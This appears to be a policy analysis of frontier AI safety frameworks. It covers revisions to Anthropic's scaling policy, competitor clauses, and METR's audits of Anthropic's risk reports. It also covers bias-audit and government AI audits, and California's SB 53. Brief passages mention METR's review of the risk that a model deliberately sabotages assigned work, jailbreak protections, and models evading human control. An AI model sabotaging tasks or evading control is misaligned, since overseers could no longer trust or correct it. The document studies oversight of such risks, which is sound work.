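Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to study, because the company keeps old versions online and gives reasons for most changes. The October 2024 revision, in which it disclosed the three-day delay, also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that the short interval led to rushed testing, and rushed testers can easily underestimate what a model can do. The company was probably acting on what it had learned about testing, even though loosening a rule just after breaking it looks bad, because excusing a three-day delay would not require doubling the interval.

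The next revision, in March 2025, is harder to defend. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 is meant to stop most thieves and misusers who lack a state's backing. The company had promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise about two months before it first released a model under ASL-3, arguing that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels. Anthropic recorded the change in the policy's change log, but on its website it describes that version's changes as minor and leaves this one out.

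On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed that standard's security requirements. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have or can request access to systems that process model weights. The earlier wording had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that theft by a few skilled employees mattered little to the danger in question, which was large numbers of novices getting help with weapons, because novices would more likely get that help through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards.

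That is a reasonable argument, and Anthropic could have made it at any time. But Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work on the policy, writes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that some people had understood the standard to cover such insiders, and that covering them in the time available would have been unrealistic. If they had read it correctly, the edit replaced a requirement Anthropic could not meet by the release with one it could, which is close to Castine's position. The release of Claude Opus 4 is still evidence that the policy made Anthropic prepare stronger safeguards, but the company had narrowed part of the requirement the week before.

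### What version 3.0 changed

The February 24, 2026 revision went much further. The table compares it with the version Anthropic had used since May 2025.

| Situation | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Use equally strong interim measures. Failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is adequate | No general duty to stop. Publish goals and report whether the company met them |
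| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own, but must admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Anthropic may proceed partly because it adds little risk, but must explain this and get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| AI could double the pace of AI progress | Security against theft by states, at minimum | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work and alignment tests. Security against states becomes a recommendation to the whole industry |
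| Reporting | Summaries when it releases a model | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models used only inside the company |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the board that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing what it calls a highly capable model, one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their safety. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

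Other parts became stricter. If a risk report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an opinion. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request these reviews and approve the reviewers. The same month, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, though this does not commit it to doing so.

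The difference between the two texts had a practical effect within nine months. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Version 2.2 had a very similar threshold, which also counted projected acceleration, and required security against state-level thieves once the threshold was met. Karnofsky had written in February that he saw no plausible way to reach that level of security within about two years without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the company's work just as severely. If he was right, the old text would have required Anthropic to stop in November or invoke the policy's exception for careless rivals.

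### The company's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cited competition. Futurism reports that he told TIME "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the policy, if careful developers stopped, the least careful would also set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

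Karnofsky puts more weight on the pressure the old rule created inside the company to find its models harmless. He also thought the pause it would have forced at the higher thresholds would bring the public little benefit. The rule also made planning harder, because the next level of security seemed out of reach and the company had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and ordinary improvements that would not meet the requirement.

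Karnofsky contrasts this with the rule on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. Protecting against them was hard but possible, and required many departments to cooperate on filters, customer complaints and exemptions. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved its current protection without something like the policy. Version 3.0 therefore relies on a public roadmap of goals that are meant to be ambitious but achievable. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them, launching a set of security research projects and finishing an internal report. Those are modest tests of the new approach, since starting a project is much easier than succeeding at it.

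Some of the concerns behind the rewrite were already known, so it is unclear how much of the change came from learning. METR's first post on such policies, in 2023, suggested an escape clause to deal with the threat from competitors, and version 2.2 contained one. Karnofsky also says he had long known that strong regulation looked unlikely, and that when he first promoted these policies he thought security against theft by states was unachievable on a short timetable.

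One real lesson he describes is that tests did not reveal the fairly clear line he had expected between safe and dangerous models. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite running a randomized controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused with evidence this unclear would struggle to persuade anyone else to stop. This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would work as a warning to others, but a weaker reason to continue building the model, because a pause also limits what the company's own model can do.

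Version 3.0 is a mixed case by the tests for Norwell and Castine. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and no particular model was waiting for approval. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and two weeks before the rewrite Anthropic reported that ruling out a lower threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company saw that a burdensome rule was close to applying, decided the rule was wrong, and removed it first. Others can judge the company's reasons because it was open about them, but one of its aims was to avoid the burden.

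### The critics

Model Republic quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns, so even a company founded for safety would have to behave like any other. They were right that a company would drop the commitment, but Karnofsky's account doesn't confirm their explanation. He writes about distorted judgments and unreachable goals, and doesn't mention demands from investors.

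Other critics care more about the broken expectation. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes one of the abandoned commitments as a promise not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment and invited outsiders to hold the company to it. If so, Anthropic gained trust because people read the policy as firmer than its text, which had always included an exception for careless rivals in a footnote. Karnofsky accepts that people easily got the impression that the promise was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

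In November 2026, the signatories of a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that they accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organizers cited the company's decision to drop its pause commitment. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

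Karnofsky, on Anthropic's side, had already answered some of this criticism. He argues that pausing in the current political climate would make the company look "deluded and over-alarmist" and would help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise. He also expects that no frontier developer would pause for long because of such a policy, so admitting this gives regulators an accurate picture. That is a persuasive argument for honesty, but it doesn't address the objections of people who relied on the promise while it was in force.

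### Clauses about competitors

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

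The last condition limits how far standards can fall. If two companies both had this clause, the one with weaker safeguards could not use it, because its safeguards would have to be stronger than the other's. The stronger one could lower its safeguards only to just above the weaker one's. But a single developer with no framework could allow both to drop nearly to its own level. The requirement to acknowledge an adjustment is useful whatever rivals do, because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had made one.

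Google DeepMind's clause is looser. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 3.0 of its framework lets the company consider how much risk it adds relative to competitors when deciding on a release, which the previous version did not provide for. This comparison is reasonable when a rival already sells an equally dangerous model, but much weaker when the rival's model is only expected, because each company can then cite the other's plans to justify its own release.

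### Changes without reasons

Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new frameworks of two companies that revised theirs during the study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised outside testing of its safeguards, but in the August 2025 version it said only that it might show outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also promised in the draft to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the later version says it "may" do so. These changes are partly excusable because the first text was a draft.

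In its finished framework, Google DeepMind had committed to updating its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) as its testing and its understanding of threats developed. Under the revised version, it may update them if it considers this necessary. One threshold had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration, but now refers only to "historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with an "appropriate governance function".

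Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with Anthropic's version 3.0, for which the company published extensive reasons. They also point out that a company may simplify its text while its practice stays the same or improves, and that some changes may correct earlier mistakes.

A change log, a dated list of what a company changed and why, would let readers check such cases without comparing two documents line by line. Even Anthropic's change log has gaps. Anthropic also publishes a redline, a copy with every change marked, for most of its recent versions, but not for version 3.0, by far the biggest change. The log entry for that version is two sentences long and refers readers to an announcement. A complete rewrite is hard to mark up, but the company could still have listed each old commitment and said whether it had kept, changed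 or dropped it.

### Can a self-imposed rule survive competition?

Behind Kaplan's remark and the 2024 prediction is a general argument:

1. Sooner or later, a strict rule will require a company to stop while its rivals continue.
2. Stopping will cost the company more than it can bear.
3. Stopping will do little for safety, because the rivals will build similar models anyway.
4. Changing the rule costs much less than obeying it.

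The company will therefore change the rule before obeying it.

The first premise holds only for rules that require safeguards the company can't build in time. Anthropic met the ASL-3 rule on jailbreaks while continuing to release models, so competition gave it no reason to abandon the rule. Version 3.0 keeps the jailbreak protections.

The second premise is untested at Anthropic because the company never had to pause, as its safeguards were ready when Claude Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic gave up the rule because it forecast a situation in which one developer pauses while others race ahead, which version 3.0 says "has not yet arisen".

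The closest evidence comes from OpenAI, which paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and withheld a finished model in September while its rivals carried on. A large developer can evidently survive delays of that length. These cases provide little evidence about a pause lasting years, and OpenAI's framework was not the main reason for either decision.

The third premise depends on who is ahead. Anthropic accepts in its appendix on competitors that a company with a clear lead can reduce the danger by waiting. In a close race, whether waiting helps depends on how rivals would react, and Anthropic's own accounts differ on this. The policy describes a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but nobody wants to go first. Karnofsky writes that he doesn't see the race as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders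 would treat a pause as an opportunity.

Promises to stop when others stop could help if the policy is right, but if Karnofsky is right, they will achieve little and only rules that bind every developer would work. There may be some demand for such promises, since Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

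The fourth premise is true at present. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework took a year of internal work, needed the board's approval, and lost the company some trust, but these burdens are small compared with a pause of months or years. Others can also change them more easily than any other part of the argument. For example, if a company had to apply its old rule to every model already in testing, it could still correct a bad rule for future models, but it would gain nothing by revising the rule a week before a release.

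## What auditors have found

Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's framework, but outsiders need to see the company's records to know whether staff followed either one. In an audit, someone other than the team responsible gets access to this evidence and uses it to check the company's work against stated criteria.

If an association of hospitals sent a statistician to Larkfield, the invented company, to rerun the urgency test and report whether the program passed, that would be an audit. If Larkfield's engineers ran the test and published the score, it would be a company report, like a system card. If the statistician only asked the engineers whether they test every update, it would be a survey. A certificate shows that an organization passed an audit, but not how narrowly or on what evidence, so we would learn little about what the auditors found from even an exact count of ISO/IEC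 42001 certificates.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is the best-studied law requiring AI audits. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

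The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each race and sex, which is the rate at which a tool selects that group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the city's law doesn't require employers to act when an audit finds a disparity. The paper also cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

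Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent student investigators to look for audits as a job applicant would. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) had posted a notice to candidates. These are not compliance rates, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgment. An employer whose recruiters consider the score but make their own decisions may be exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone that it considers itself exempt.

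Of the 373 employers with no posted audit, some may use no such software, some may use it in a way the law doesn't cover, and some may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this result null compliance, because an applicant who finds no audit can't tell which is the case. Researchers had the same difficulty interpreting companies' silence about the White House commitments, but here the difficulty comes from the text of a law.

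The audits that employers do publish are also hard to interpret. Nearly all of those Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most hiring tools treat groups similarly, but an employer that gets a ratio of 0.6 can also stop using the tool, or decide that its recruiters never gave the score much weight, and publish nothing. Publishing the result would give evidence to any rejected candidate who wants to sue. The fine for a first violation is only $500, so employers have a strong incentive to stay silent.

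In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city agency that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 among the same companies. These remain possible violations because the comptroller has authority over public bodies, not private employers. However, the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases.

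The city had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that had disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's press release, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The student study would lead one to expect this, since an agency that looks for faulty audits on company websites will miss a company that never posted one. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, did little checking on its own initiative and reviewed the posted audits inadequately. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

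### Audits of governments' own AI

Governments also write rules for their own use of AI, and public audit offices have the access to check whether agencies follow them. These offices have mostly found that agencies don't have a reliable list of the AI they use.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of AI uses that 23 agencies were supposed to keep. In *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023), it reported that 20 of them listed about 1,200 current and planned uses, while three said they had none. Fifteen of the 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. In *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO found that 11 agencies listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect better record-keeping rather than more use of AI.

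For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit closely examined nine algorithms against requirements it had already published and found that three met all the basic ones. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court asked 70 organizations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms. The later study covers far more systems but relies on self-reporting, as surveys do. However, the organizations had little reason to claim falsely that they had not assessed risks, so the true position is unlikely to be much better than they reported.

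Since 2024, central government departments in the United Kingdom have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly affects decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that only 33 records existed. The compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody had published how many tools should have had a record.

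A 2023 audit by New York's comptroller found that New York City lacked "an effective AI governance framework", City & State (2023) reported. The comptroller's April 2025 audit of state agencies found no inventory of their AI and too little central guidance to ensure that the systems were accurate. The agencies' uses of AI included monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driver's license applications, according to the comptroller's statement in Public Personnel Law (2025).

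The comptroller's office published a new report on the city in August 2026. According to City & State (2026), it described the city's reliance on agencies to report their own AI tools, among other practices. The city replied that its latest annual report, in March, had documented a record number of tools. That is some progress, but an agency won't report software it doesn't recognize as AI, and an auditor who starts from the agency's list won't find that software either.

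### A proposal for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a system of outside audits for frontier developers. Auditors would use non-public information, such as training records, computing allocations and staff interviews, to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Most outside assessments so far have used only public information and public products. Where companies have granted more access, they have done so under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

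The proposal covers the whole company as well as individual models, because dangerous systems may run only inside the company and a good test score doesn't show that anyone who can stop a release will read it. Auditors would also state the conditions under which their conclusions hold and withdraw them when those conditions change, because findings about AI systems can go out of date within weeks.

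Some audits could be less thorough than others. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly concerns particular systems | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
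| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer of the company's statements for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A company determined to mislead its auditors could probably do so today. An AAL-1 audit is much better at catching honest mistakes, weak arguments and wishful thinking than deliberate deception.

The paper has more than 40 authors, some of whom work for organizations, including METR, that would carry out audits or insure audited companies. These authors have a stake in the growth of auditing, and they also have most of the practical experience. The paper says that being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with every claim.

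### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most detailed outside scrutiny so far. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that a model might deliberately undermine work it was given. METR acknowledged at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR found that Anthropic's report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally presented its evidence clearly but would have benefited from more analysis in places.

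Later in 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up AI research. In May it published *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from February. On November 5 it published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a report from August, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of its own.

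| Document | Non-public evidence METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May review | Survey questions, an internal review of the report, some results of internal tracking, written answers | Could redact sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither |
| November review | The private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |
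| November assessment | Benchmark scores of unreleased models, training data, forecasts, about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### Sixteen employees and a 50% option

The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

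The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could still have written, as it did, that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", below 1%, or letting participants enter any number.

Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think anyone had pressed the employees hard. But following up only on the worrying answers can bias the result. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which made the statement about all participants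 inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the point from an updated version of its review.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of customer use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A pass-or-fail certificate would have recorded only a pass, and Anthropic might have used the same survey for the next, more capable model.

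METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research, but AI could speed up progress enormously without it. For example, AI might carry out every experiment while people still chose the direction of the research. Later evidence has supported this objection. By November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI, although AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own.

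### Was the threshold crossed?

The August risk report raised the question of whether Anthropic had reached its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

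METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Neither side had to be dishonest, since 1.97 is below two. But readers of the public sentence would have thought Anthropic was further from its threshold than the company itself believed, and only someone with the private version could have known this. Five days after METR's review, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold.

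For the separate assessment, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29. On a composite of many benchmarks, they found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If the pace had exactly doubled, AI's contribution alone would have brought it to about 1.8 times the old one. The uncertainty is much larger than the gap between 1.8 and 2, so it's unclear from these figures whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold by October. Mowshowitz's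 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic had crossed it.

### What the redactions cost

Readers can check the benchmark part of the November assessment, but that part alone is consistent with either almost no acceleration or nearly a tripling. METR's firmer conclusion depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where the redactions mattered but not what they covered.

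Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the material was commercially sensitive and useful to rivals. The reason is serious, since publishing methods for faster AI research could worsen the danger METR was measuring, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason. METR had read the redacted passages and could in principle judge which motive applied, but it recorded Anthropic's rationale without endorsing it.

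Anthropic also controlled what METR could ask for. Bot Mutiny reports that partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and making models more capable. The check would have shown outsiders how much of its main resource a company that promises safety research devotes to it, which no framework or benchmark reveals.

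The terms have improved in one respect. In the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, and METR said it hoped the company would in future have only the right to redact. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff would get access similar to employees' and would publish their results. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in the company's offices, though Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. This access goes beyond what the White House accord asks of its signatories.

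### Auditors who need their clients

An auditor who depends on a client for income has a reason to be lenient. New York's employers commission their own bias audits, and the results would not show whether an employer had chosen its auditor for leniency. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a favorable auditor. They also recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and urge research into other ways to pay auditors.

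METR is funded by donations and took no fee from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the company's models and can't do this work without the company's consent. In November it acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A small organization can do little more than that when the companies it assesses are also the main employers in its field.

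Auditors' relationships with the companies they assess can considerably affect what they publish. Early in 2026, METR assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that METR's working relationships with the companies shaped the process. Companies could drop out without public notice, METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims. METR deserves credit for admitting this. But because companies could leave quietly, the public sees only the assessments they were willing to finish and can't count the rest, which is the problem Wright and colleagues found in New York.

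### Criteria that are too easy or too vague

Audit criteria limit how strict auditors can be. A hiring tool that picked candidates at random would have impact ratios close to 1 for every large group, so it would do very well in a New York bias audit, although it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best applicants. The required ratios cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still do well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also leave open whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore follow the rules and reach different results for the same employer.

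The company under audit may also have written the criteria. If the hospitals' statistician checks Larkfield only against Larkfield's own policy, the company passes no matter how long its Spanish-speaking patients wait. METR partly avoided this problem at Anthropic by asking whether the company's argument supported its conclusion, which is how it found the gap between full automation and faster progress. It would have had much less to report if it had asked only whether Anthropic had carried out the survey it described.

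Vague criteria give an auditor nothing definite to test. The personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to confirm or refute, so talk of verification is premature. Cotra would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, gathering evidence on open questions and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the auditors too, and companies would find it harder to hire friendly ones.

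Brundage and colleagues agree that audits need meaningful standards, but they doubt that publication is enough, because some of the evidence is legitimately secret and takes expertise to interpret. The November assessment supports both views. The public learned about the acceleration only because METR had access that no company would grant to everyone, but the public can't evaluate most of METR's reasons. For questions this unsettled, Cotra's approach seems better wherever the evidence can be safely published. A trusted auditor's verdict is more useful for narrow promises, such as requiring two people to approve each access to the model weights.

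Timing limits even a good audit. METR began reviewing the February report on March 6 and published its review on May 8. By then Anthropic had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the report nor the review applied to it.

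## What happens when a framework gains legal force

METR could examine Anthropic's records only on terms the company accepted, whereas a government can demand records and sue. Since January 2026, California has been able to sue the largest frontier developers for breaking their own frameworks, because SB 53 legally requires them to follow what they publish. The legislature left most of the content to the companies, so the strength of this requirement depends on what each company writes.

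### How SB 53 works

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the statute, shows that the law applies in full only to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The company's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. All ten concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping someone make a weapon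 of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are good enough.

Several duties then apply to the published text:

- When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. A system card can serve this purpose.
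- If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework.

The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could read it later.

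A company that fails to meet any of these duties or to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. A company that makes a false statement can argue that it acted reasonably and in good faith, but the statute has no such exemption for misreading a framework. So in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, even if OpenAI sincerely misread an ambiguous rule, that would not by itself excuse a breach.

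The $1 million maximum penalty is small for companies of this size. Model Republic reports that Anthropic was nearing $20 billion a year in revenue in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. KPMG writes that all three state laws require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents. Illinois, whose governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, also requires annual independent audits of whether large developers follow their own frameworks. New York's legislature had passed a similar rule, but NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that it was dropped in negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

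An Illinois auditor will be able to see records that watchdogs can't. But the developer writes the criteria for its own audit, which gives it more control over the audit than employers have under New York City's Local Law 144.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and further duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet these duties, but providers that don't sign it must comply in some other way. Signatories submit their safety frameworks to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, and the public may see only a summary. In California, companies are legally bound by the framework they publish. European regulators may therefore start with more information than Californian ones, but the European public has less to check a company against.

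CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. According to Model Republic, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, but did not propose a federal requirement for frameworks.

### One company, two frameworks

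Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Model Republic describes the legal document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them.

OpenAI did something similar in May 2026, when it named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU Code. The Preparedness Framework remains in place, and OpenAI calls it "the foundation" of its approach.

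The risk definitions in OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, overlap with those in its Preparedness Framework. The highest tier for cyber offense, Tier 3, has almost the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, and Tier 2 for biological and chemical threats repeats the comparison with tools available in 2021. The consequences of a rating differ more. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High or Critical rating triggers particular duties. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it doesn't tie any safeguard to a particular tier.

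OpenAI had a legitimate reason to write a second document, because the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while the law's is 50. A company that relied only on the Preparedness Framework could overlook disasters that the legislature wanted it to prevent.

It is unclear whether a company can choose which of its documents are binding under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk, and both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Preparedness Framework fit that description. An attorney general could argue that these detailed documents count too. The companies could answer that the law requires them to publish "a" framework and comply with it, and that they have said which one it is. Even if a court agreed with the companies, the ban on misleading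 statements about managing catastrophic risk would still cover what they say about their voluntary policies.

### The missing risk tiers

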